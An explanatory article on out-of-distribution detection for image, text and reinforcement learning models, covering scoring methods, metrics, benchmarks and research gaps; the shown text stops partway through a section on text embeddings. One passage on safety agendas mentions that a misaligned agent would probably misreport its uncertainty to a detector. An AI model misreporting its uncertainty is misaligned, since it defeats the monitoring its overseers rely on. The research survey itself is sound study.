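# Out-of-distribution detection for text and reinforcement learning agents, and why it lags behind image work

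## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike its training data. A system that can do this can then decline to answer, ask a person, or hand over to something simpler. Statisticians have studied outliers for decades, but work on the problem in deep learning is recent. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The 2016 paper also set the usual way of testing a detector, which is to train a model on one existing dataset and present it with another.

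Two examples show why out-of-distribution detection is needed. In the first, a programmer asks a coding model to extend a program that relies on a company's private library, which is not in the model's training data. The model writes calls to functions with plausible names and arguments, as fluently as it would for a public library. In the second, a technician at a data centre recalibrates a temperature sensor, which then reads two degrees higher. The learned cooling controller processes the new readings like the old ones and adjusts the plant as if the room had warmed. Both systems produce confident output and neither raises an error. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that classifiers often "fail silently" in the same way.

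### Training data and distribution shift

If a classifier learned to tell cats from dogs using daylight photographs, its training distribution is the source of those photographs and their labels, written as a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. The training photographs are a sample from this distribution, so a new daylight picture of a cat is in-distribution even though the classifier has never processed that picture.

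A photograph of an airplane is an example of semantic shift if the classifier never saw airplanes in training, because none of its possible answers is correct. In background shift, which many papers call covariate shift, the class is known but the style, source or recording conditions have changed, as when a cat is photographed at night or drawn as a cartoon. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes background shift as a change in P(X) alone, and semantic shift as a change in P(Y) that also changes P(X). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) adds that P(Y | X) stays constant under covariate shift, so the same input should still get the same label. The causes it lists include blurred cameras, vibrating sensor mounts, and a software module that works in Celsius inside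 a system that assumes Fahrenheit.

The same division works for text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) splits an input into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not. Book reviews are a background shift for a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews, because words like "beautifully" are praise in both. A request for meal vouchers is a semantic shift for an assistant that books flights. Real inputs often show both shifts at once.

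Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how far they lie from the training data. For the cat and dog classifier, a wolf would be near OOD and an airplane far OOD. Whether an input counts as unfamiliar also depends on what it is compared with. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the domain that designers intend a system to cover from the data they collected. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese traffic sign falls outside the intended domain. A rare European sign falls inside it, but a recogniser may not have learned the sign because few training images contain it. A detector tuned to the intended domain would accept the rare sign, while one tuned to the training data should flag it.

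### Neighbouring problems

Most people who show the classifier a cat at night want it to answer "cat", not raise an alarm. A separate line of work, domain generalisation, aims to get the right answer under background shift, so Yang and colleagues call detecting background shift controversial. They allow exceptions. A hospital may want a medical classifier to refuse any image that deviates from its training data. Many reinforcement learning agents, such as those that play games, were never meant to work in another environment, so any change in their input may count as OOD.

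A model can get familiar inputs wrong and unfamiliar ones right, and Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting mistakes and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as separate tasks. Their classifier for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, misclassified 20.7% of ordinary test images, all of them in-distribution. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews reached 93.8% accuracy on other film reviews and 94.4% on reviews of businesses. A detector that flagged all the business reviews would have been right that they came from a different source, but it wouldn't have helped anyone who wanted to know their sentiment. Calibration is a third property, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of rain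 following 70% of the forecasts that put its chance at 70%.

Attackers can fool a network with adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network misclassifies even though they closely resemble training examples, often so closely that a person cannot see the difference. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) calls these a particularly hard case of OOD data, and some methods target both adversarial examples and other OOD inputs. But an attacker can keep altering an input until the detector misses it, so good results on accidental shifts, such as a recalibrated sensor, are weak evidence that a detector will catch deliberate ones.

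### Language models and reinforcement learning agents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary being next. It generates text by repeatedly picking a token according to these probabilities and appending it. The network represents each token as an embedding, a long list of numbers that successive layers revise using the other tokens. A detector can use either the next-token probabilities or the embeddings. A model that writes code has no short list of classes, so semantic shift must be defined more loosely, such as the appearance of a topic or library that was missing from the training data.

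A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting. At each time step it receives a description of the current state, such as temperatures and server load, and takes an action, such as setting a fan speed. It then gets a reward, a number that might rise with energy saved and fall with overheating, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy is the rule that picks the actions. A transition is one step from a state and an action to the next state, and a trajectory is the whole sequence of transitions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of future rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

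Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* that a reinforcement learning agent has no labels, so the distinction between semantic and background shift does not transfer directly. They classify each change by where it enters the loop between agent and environment. An observation fault (their "sensory anomaly") changes what the agent senses while the world behaves as before. A dynamics change (their "semantic anomaly") changes the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, as altered gravity would for a simulated robot. The recalibrated thermometer and a smudge on a robot's camera lens are both observation faults. The smudge distorts a whole series of readings systematically, unlike random noise that changes at every step.

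### Four basic scores

A detector computes a number for each input and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold. Papers differ on the sign. With the convention that a higher score means a less familiar input, Hendrycks and Gimpel's original baseline is one minus the maximum softmax probability. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

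$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad s_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=1-\max_k p(k\mid x).$$

If a classifier's logits are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.67, and the score, which is one minus that probability, is 0.33. Doubling all three logits raises the probability to 0.87 and lowers the score to 0.13. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed much misplaced confidence to the exponential in softmax. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

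The score relies on the classifier spreading its probability over the known classes when an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that being unsure which known label fits differs from being unsure whether any of them fits. An airplane may have the features that the classifier uses to tell dogs from cats and be confidently labeled a dog, while an ambiguous picture of a real cat gets a high score. Even so, they describe the baseline as highly competitive on standard benchmarks.

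Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked one layer further back, at the features $f(x)$ from which the classifier computes its logits. From the training data they calculate the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

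$$s_{\mathrm{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse matrix scales the displacement. Suppose two unrelated features normally have standard deviations of 10 and 1. A displacement of 5 then adds 0.25 to the score along the first feature and 25 along the second.

The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of every class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud of the same shape, and that the features capture whatever is new about the input. Li and colleagues showed how the second assumption can fail by training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then testing it on dogs. Nothing in training had required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the features of the two overlapped heavily. A dog scored higher than a familiar image in 53.7% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

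Ensemble disagreement needs several models. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train the same network a number of times, five by default, from different random starting weights and with the data in a different order. If $p_m$ is the prediction of member $m$ and $p_E$ the average over all $M$ members, the score is

$$s_{\mathrm{Ens}}(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_m(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_E(y\mid x)\big).$$

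KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. For a model that predicts a quantity, such as the next temperature, the variance of the members' predictions can serve the same purpose. This assumes that training makes the members agree where there are data but leaves them free to differ elsewhere. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on handwritten digits, the members disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit. They agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1.

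The last of the four, negative log-likelihood, comes from a generative model, which estimates how probable the input itself is. For a model that predicts a sequence one element at a time, as language models do, the score is

$$s_{\mathrm{NLL}}(x)=-\log p(x)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 have a negative log-likelihood of 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.77. Longer texts have larger sums, so researchers usually divide by the number of tokens, which gives 0.92 here. The exponential of that average, about 2.5, is the perplexity. Using this score assumes that a model trained to assign high probability to its training data will assign low probability to everything else.

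Softmax confidence and likelihood respond to different shifts. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* explains the difference by separating semantic features from background features. If background features are independent of the label, they cancel out of $p(y\mid x)$, so an ideal classifier's confidence doesn't depend on them. The likelihood $p(x)$ depends on both kinds of features, so a detector based on it can respond to a change of style even when the topic is familiar.

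### Why unfamiliar data can have a high likelihood

A generative model can assign higher likelihood to out-of-distribution data than to data like its training set, even though likelihood seems the most direct measure of familiarity. In a well-known experiment from *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, an image model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Negative log-likelihood, where lower values mean higher likelihood, averaged 3.464 bits per dimension (per colour value of each pixel) on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.389 on SVHN. Each image has 3,072 such values, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was higher by about 3,300 bits per image. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign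 higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

Part of the explanation is that, for images, $p(x)$ is a density. The probability of landing in a region is roughly the density there times the region's volume, so a tiny region can have a high density but a low probability. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-dimensional model that has two clumps. In a version with invented numbers, a pancake-shaped clump, with a spread of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in the third, holds 99% of the probability. A needle-shaped clump, with a spread of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other two, holds the remaining 1%. The density at the centre of the needle is then about ten times the density at the centre of the pancake, yet only one sample in a hundred comes from the needle. Simple images are like the needle because they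 vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so a model can give them a high density and almost never generate one.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) makes the related argument that familiar data belong to a "typical set", which need not include the points of highest density. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads. But we expect to see around 60 heads, because far more sequences have about that many. Repetitive text is like the all-heads sequence, since repetition sharply raises the probability that a language model assigns to a passage.

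None of this explains why training puts so much density on simple images. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues proposed variance as the cause. SVHN pixels vary less than CIFAR-10 pixels, and under certain approximations the less variable dataset gets the higher likelihood. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) tested this in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* by adding faint noise to the SVHN images. The noise raised their pixel variance from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but the likelihood ranking reversed completely, so variance cannot be the cause.

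Lu and colleagues also found the preference for simple images within a single dataset. They ranked CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density and by how small their files became under JPEG compression, and the two rankings correlated at between 0.58 and 0.90 for four kinds of model. One model, DINOv2, did not fit the pattern on CIFAR-10, which they attribute to enlarging the small images to suit it. Two of three models still ranked the test images from simple to complex after training on a single complex image. A likelihood score therefore partly measures complexity, whatever the training data, and Lu and colleagues leave the cause as an open problem.

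### Measuring a detector

Detectors score cases on different scales, so researchers compare them by how well they rank unfamiliar cases above familiar ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of unfamiliar cases caught against the share of familiar cases wrongly flagged. The area equals the chance that a random unfamiliar case scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

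Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three unfamiliar inputs score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Matching each familiar input with each unfamiliar one gives nine pairs. The unfamiliar input scores higher in every pair except the one with 0.4 and 0.3, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

Because only the order of the scores matters, a score can be useless as a probability and still rank inputs well. In the random noise test, Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 0.90 even though the classifier's average confidence on the noise was 91%, because its confidence on real digits was generally even higher.

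AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working detector uses only one. FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones, so lower is better. In the example, catching at least 95% of the three unfamiliar inputs means catching all three, so the threshold must be just below 0.3. The familiar input at 0.4 is then wrongly flagged, which makes FPR95 one in three.

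Many image papers treat familiar data as the positive class, which reverses the measure. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar cases pass, then report how many unfamiliar cases the detector misses or catches. Lee and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier on CIFAR-100 and tested it on pictures of scenes. With 95% of familiar images accepted, their full method, which builds on the Mahalanobis score, caught 90.9% of the unfamiliar ones, against 45.6% for the best earlier method. Figures under the two conventions are not comparable. Both also report performance at a threshold set using unfamiliar examples or a fixed share of familiar ones, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold without knowing what will go wrong or how often.

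A detector's usefulness depends heavily on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct. If half the inputs were unfamiliar, its AUROC would be the same, but its AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, would be higher. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of unfamiliar cases caught. For the six scores above, averaging the precision at each unfamiliar case gives an AUPRC of (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.92.

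A random detector's AUPRC equals the share of positive cases in the test, so an AUPRC means little unless the reader knows that share and which class is positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested detection with a classifier of Reuters news stories, where 4.5% of the test stories came from subjects left out of training. The AUROC was 0.92. The AUPRC, rounded to two decimals, was 1.00 when the positive class was stories on subjects seen in training, and 0.56 when it was stories on the left-out subjects.

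## Why research concentrated on image classifiers

Papers on reinforcement learning have reported the same imbalance for five years. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) wrote in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most detection methods dealt with image classification and that they knew of no benchmark for reinforcement learning. Nasvytis and colleagues (2024) still found research on reinforcement learning "more limited" than research on supervised and unsupervised learning, although interest had grown. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) wrote in *OOD-RL-Bench* that benchmarks typically evaluate image classifiers or static datasets with few variables. All three papers introduce new benchmarks or test scenarios, so their authors had a reason to stress the lack of earlier ones, but rough counts support their claims.

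### The size of the gap

The main benchmark for image detectors is *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a shared codebase with fixed datasets and measures. It was released with more than 30 methods. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) raised the number to 40 and counted 19 in a rival library, PyTorch-OOD. For reinforcement learning, OOD-RL-Bench started in 2026 with eight detectors and nine kinds of injected fault, all tested on one simulated task, landing a spacecraft. Earlier reinforcement learning benchmarks were also small. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used three tasks, and Nasvytis and colleagues count seven in a 2021 benchmark by Danesh and Fern and four in a later one by Haider and colleagues. The number of methods in a codebase is only a rough measure of how much research exists, but the difference is large.

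Text has received less attention than images but more than reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes itself as the first review to focus on natural language processing (NLP). It appeared two years after a comparable survey for computer vision. Work on large language models started later still. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) found little research on detection designed for them. *AP-OOD* (2026) presents a text detector and tests it on the kind of network that large language models use, but leaves applying such methods to the models themselves as future work.

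Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for broader research in their 2021 safety agenda, which put anomaly detection under monitoring, one of four areas they wanted the field to work on. They compared future operators of AI systems to the staff of nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, who need early warning of hazards but stop heeding alarms that are usually false. A detector could alert the operators and switch the system to a fail-safe policy. The settings they said needed more study included changes to a system's environment, network intrusions, malware and biosafety.

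In a later post for readers concerned with existential risk, Hendrycks and a co-author gave anomaly detection their top rating for importance and a middle rating for neglectedness. The most cited paper on anomaly detection had a little over 1,000 citations, while one paper on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. They considered detection for text more neglected than the area as a whole. They also listed objections, including that an alarm may come too late to stop a dangerous system and that detecting a hazard does not remove it.

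Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* proposes a research agenda with two halves, detecting out-of-distribution situations and deciding what to do after an alarm. Plaut argues that many safety failures come from differences between training and deployment, and that no training set can cover every situation. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on clear worktops may find a vase in the way. Its training data don't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so the robot should detect that the situation is new and ask. Plaut observes that researchers have studied detection widely in image classification but less in agents, where the safety risks are greatest.

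The two agendas want detectors for different purposes. Hendrycks and his co-author hope for a watchdog that could spot rogue AI systems. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty, and proposes detection as part of training an agent to be cautious, not as a way to catch one that is hiding something. Both agendas extend well beyond image classifiers, so a lack of interest among safety researchers does not explain the gap. The practical demands of running experiments explain more of it.

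### Ready-made pairs of datasets

A researcher with a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 can download a second image dataset and treat every picture in it as unfamiliar. Nobody has to label the images by hand, because the dataset each one came from serves as its label. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists the usual choices from OpenOOD: CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet for near-OOD images, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes for far-OOD images. Because researchers use the same pairs of datasets, they can compare a new method with dozens of old ones in a single table, which gives them a reason to keep working on images.

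Researchers still work on image benchmarks. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a model with ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, as the familiar data and five OpenOOD test sets as the unfamiliar data. Its AUROC is 0.997 on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, but only 0.80 on SSB-hard, a set of near OOD classes. New papers can still improve results on the hard pairs of datasets, although the easy pairs are nearly solved.

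Text also has ready-made pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data, so convenient data cannot fully explain why work on text lags behind. Lang and colleagues describe researchers who hold some classes out of a text collection, or who take unfamiliar examples from a different one. Text even has an advantage over images, because swapping words or phrases in a familiar sentence can produce good unfamiliar examples if someone filters the results carefully, while adding noise to an image's pixels has worked less well.

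Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro blamed the lag in reinforcement learning on a shortage of unfamiliar examples, though their own benchmark shows how easily a simulator can make them. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, they set gravity, the pole's length and three other quantities to between a tenth and ten times their normal values. They altered a pendulum task in a similar way and corrupted the screen images of the video game Pong. The settings they list add up to 150 altered environments.

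Researchers had not agreed on which alterations to the environment to use. Two earlier groups had each built their own environments, which made their results hard to compare. It is also unclear whether an alteration such as tenfold gravity resembles anything a deployed controller will meet. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro partly addressed this by testing detectors only on altered environments in which the trained agent failed. This keeps the test relevant to safety, but it excludes unfamiliar environments that the agent handles well, so the test cannot show whether a detector is responding to unfamiliarity or to failure.

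### Labels, outputs and feedback

Many detector scores were designed for classifiers. The maximum softmax probability needs a fixed list of classes, and the standard Mahalanobis score needs the mean of each class. Lang and colleagues point out that most image methods assume a fixed set of classes, while a translation or summarisation system produces a sequence of words. An early error can affect everything that follows. If a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens writes a 200-token answer, it produces 200 probability distributions, which a detector has to combine. A low maximum probability at one position may only mean that several synonyms would fit. The input is also more complicated, since the meaning of a message can depend on earlier turns in the conversation, whereas most image models take one picture at a time.

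Researchers can get around some of these obstacles. Mittag and colleagues apply the Mahalanobis distance to control by fitting a single mean and covariance to all the training states or transitions, without using classes. An agent that chooses among a few actions can also assign a probability to each action, much like a classifier does with classes.

Control is further complicated because an agent's actions help determine its next observations, whereas a classifier's answer has no effect on which photograph comes next. Suppose the recalibrated sensor in the data centre reads two degrees too high. The controller cools the room more than it should, and the other sensors accurately report temperatures lower than any in training. Anyone testing a detector has to decide whether those later readings count as part of the fault. Editing a recording of normal operation will not reproduce them, because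 the controller in the recording never reacted to the false reading.

Nasvytis and colleagues found that early reinforcement learning benchmarks tended to add fresh random noise at every step or to make one fixed change, such as altering gravity. A detector could then judge each step by itself, as if it were a separate image.

Feedback from actions does not fully explain the lag, because detection has also lagged for factory sensor recordings, which are ordered in time but involve no agent choosing actions. *TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) describes the area as under-explored and reports that most leading methods performed poorly on such data. Methods that model a network's internal features looked more promising.

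### Early work on text and dialogue

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their original baseline on text and speech as well as images. Developers of dialogue systems have also long needed to recognise requests that their systems cannot handle, a task they call out-of-scope detection. A typical system sorts each message into one of a fixed set of intents, such as checking a balance or booking a table, and will pick one even when none fits.

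Text research has its own out-of-distribution datasets. CLINC150, from 2019, has 150 intents and 1,200 out-of-scope queries. Annotators produced about 4,000 unfamiliar examples for ROSTD. These datasets are in one respect better than the pairs of datasets used in standard image tests, because people labelled the text examples as out of scope, whereas an image counts as unfamiliar only because of the dataset it came from.

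Lang and colleagues name intent classification, which sorts messages by what the user wants, as the most common application of out-of-distribution detection in language processing. They also say that researchers in the field rarely study the case where the familiar data have no labels. Text research therefore advanced furthest where the task most resembled image classification. The widest gap in research is between classifiers, whether of images or text, and systems that write or act.

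The gap with image work has narrowed. Mittag and colleagues list several earlier benchmarks and detectors for reinforcement learning, and they present their own work as a more controlled way to compare detectors, not as the first of its kind.

### What counts as unfamiliar for a language model

An unfamiliar input is easy to name for a classifier of cats and dogs but much harder to name for a large language model, and some people doubt that the term has a clear meaning for language models. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* attributes the shortage of research mainly to the size of the training data, which makes it difficult to say what the data leaves out. Most developers also do not publish their training data. New wording alone does not make an input unfamiliar, because almost every long prompt is a sequence of words that never occurred in training, and language models answer most such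 prompts sensibly.

Training in several phases makes the problem harder. Developers first train a model on a vast general collection of text (pretraining), then on smaller sets of instructions, conversations and preferred answers (post-training). *AP-OOD* notes that this leaves it ambiguous which distribution should count as familiar. Plaut considers the post-training data a more manageable reference, but adds that a situation missing from them may be well covered in pretraining. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, gives large pretrained models their own section partly because the definition of out-of-distribution is changing with them.

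Some things are certainly missing from a model's training text, even if no outsider can inspect it. Lang and colleagues point out that the training data stop at a cut-off date while the world keeps changing. A programming library released after that date is new to the model, and so is a company's private library.

An operator can also measure familiarity against data it does hold. For example, a company that fine-tunes a coding model on its own programs can compare each new request with those programs. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on familiar data can also improve detection. However, Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which models without fine-tuning were better at detecting unfamiliar text that came from a very different source.

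The operator can also define familiarity by the system's intended job. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* suggests treating data as out-of-distribution if they are irrelevant to the main task or deviate strongly from normal data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar "blurry" for models trained on web-scale text. Its method trains a small additional model on how the language model's internal activations change from layer to layer, to recognise inputs from outside a chosen domain. By this standard, a request for a wedding speech is unfamiliar to a coding assistant, even though the underlying model may write excellent ones. A detector built this way will catch such misuse more reliably than it catches requests the model lacks the knowledge to handle, such as one to use the company's private library, because those are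 still part of the job.

Another option is to compare inputs with those the operator used to test the system. An alarm then means that nobody has evidence of how well the system performs on this kind of input, whatever it learned in training. The operator has full access to the test inputs, but if the tests cover a narrow range, many harmless requests will look unfamiliar.

The term "out-of-distribution" can have a clear meaning for a language model once the reference data are specified. Different reference data can give opposite answers for the same prompt, so a detection result is hard to interpret if the reference data aren't reported. Where no suitable reference data are available, Plaut suggests using the model's uncertainty instead, a substitution that critics of the image methods have attacked.

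### Do image detectors measure unfamiliarity?

Li and colleagues argue that the popular image methods measure the wrong thing, because an uncertain classifier or unusual features don't show that an input comes from a different distribution. In their example, a classifier could hardly distinguish images of dogs from images of the classes it was trained on. It had only three training classes, but they found similar problems in much larger models.

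Li and colleagues first tested how well the features could separate familiar from unfamiliar data in principle. Using four models trained on ImageNet-1K, they gave a simple linear classifier examples of features from both kinds of data, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples. Even with this advantage, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from the harder unfamiliar datasets. This shows that some of the necessary information is missing from the features or hard to extract. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features, which is slightly too strong because a more flexible classifier might have separated the datasets better.

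Other information is present in the features but hard to isolate. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a particular unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked for one dataset made detection worse on others, so a designer who does not know what kind of unfamiliar data to expect cannot know which directions to keep.

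Confidence scores could be low for familiar images and high for unfamiliar ones. Classifiers are unsure which object to name in ImageNet photographs that show several, and their confidence scores separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The scores did no better than chance on pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

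Li and colleagues also tested a language model, BART, which they used to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the same kind of threshold, confidence scores missed more than 92% of examples from one unfamiliar dataset and more than 95% from another, SNLI. The SNLI result is less serious than it looks because SNLI has the same three labels as the training data, so many users would want the model to answer its examples, not flag them.

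#### Attempted repairs

The obvious fixes only partly worked. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images. In experiments by Li and colleagues, it improved detection on most tests with new classes but cut accuracy on familiar classes by more than 10% under background shift. They also tried adding an explicit "unfamiliar" class. One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unfamiliar class. It detected bottles and cans as unfamiliar but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

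Performance improves with model size, but slowly. The largest model Li and colleagues tried, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on a hard test.

Their objection to ensembles and similar methods is more theoretical. As familiar data accumulate, the models that fit them become more alike, so disagreement shrinks even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. In an experiment with three classes, detection did get worse as the training set grew. This establishes that disagreement is not the same as unfamiliarity, but ensembles may still be useful with the amounts of data that engineers usually have, especially in control, where some states are rare in training.

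Generative models do not avoid the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar rises with the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{unfamiliar}}(x)}{p_{\text{familiar}}(x)},$$

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the familiar data assigns low likelihood to anything far from 0, so it flags a familiar value of −2 as readily as an unfamiliar value of 2. Its AUROC works out at 0.86. Moving the centre of the model far below 0 makes it a terrible description of the familiar data, but it now ranks larger values as less familiar, and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

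Zhang and Wischik had already argued, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, that comparing two likelihoods is a principled method, not just a patch for the failures of likelihood. The formula above supports their argument, but the method still needs a stand-in for the unfamiliar distribution, and the result depends on how closely that stand-in resembles the unfamiliar inputs that actually arrive.

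#### Errors in the benchmarks

Some apparent failures come from flawed tests. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) examined a detector that had scored an AUROC of 0.326 on office documents, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, but the model had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of familiar data. After Balachandran removed memos from both sets of data and retrained, the detector's AUROC was 0.911. The AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.555 to 0.937.

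A check of 24 standard pairs of image datasets suggested that this mistake is uncommon. It flagged one pair, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the difficulty of the pair. Other mistakes are more widespread. Balachandran cites a 2023 study by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who found that in some popular test sets for ImageNet, more than half of the supposedly unfamiliar images showed objects from familiar classes, so a detector that correctly accepted those images would have been scored as wrong.

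The criticism by Li and colleagues still applied after the tests were corrected. Balachandran compared detectors with a classifier that had access to the right answers, in 19 settings without the error. The classifier scored an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector matched it. In the hardest case, messages from a newsgroup about Apple hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60 and the classifier scored 0.88. Even so, the Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on four held-out types of document. A score can be useful without measuring unfamiliarity directly, as long as it does not miss the dangerous cases.

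#### A warning from CoinRun

Plaut describes an experiment in which this went wrong for an agent. In the video game CoinRun, the agent trained on levels where a coin always lay at the far right, and it learned to collect the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, because nothing in training had required it to distinguish the coin from the wall.

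The researchers then let the agent hand over to a mentor for the rest of a level, and compared detectors by the reward earned for a given number of requests. An ensemble, and a method that draws a boundary around familiar data, did no better than choosing levels at random. It worked better to ask for help when the agent's preferred action had a low probability. A rule with no detector, which gave the agent a fixed chance of asking at every time step, also did better, because an agent stuck at the wall stays in the level longer and so is more likely to ask eventually. That rule works only because waiting at the wrong goal does no harm in CoinRun.

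## Detecting unfamiliar text before the model answers

Checking a message before a model responds to it is the text task closest to out-of-distribution detection for images. The detector receives one complete input and computes one score, as it would for a photograph. If the score is too high, a document classifier can pass the text to a person, a dialogue system can reply that it does not handle such requests, and a guardrail (a filter in front of a language model) can block the prompt.

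Several image methods need almost no changes when the model is a text classifier. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) tested eight of them on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, with a classification layer on top. This layer outputs one logit per class, so softmax confidence works as it does for images. Distance scores need more preparation, because they compare single vectors and a language model produces a vector for every token. The methods need further changes for models that write their answers as text, since those models have no short list of class logits.

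### From tokens to one vector

RoBERTa adds a special token to the start of every text. Its layers combine information from all positions, so the embedding of this token can represent the whole text. The main alternative is to average the embeddings of all the tokens. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, tried both methods on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups, and got almost identical results.

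The first token's embedding cannot represent the whole text in models that process text strictly from left to right, because it cannot depend on later tokens. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) instead used the last token's embedding for LLaMA, a family of such models that Meta released in 2023.

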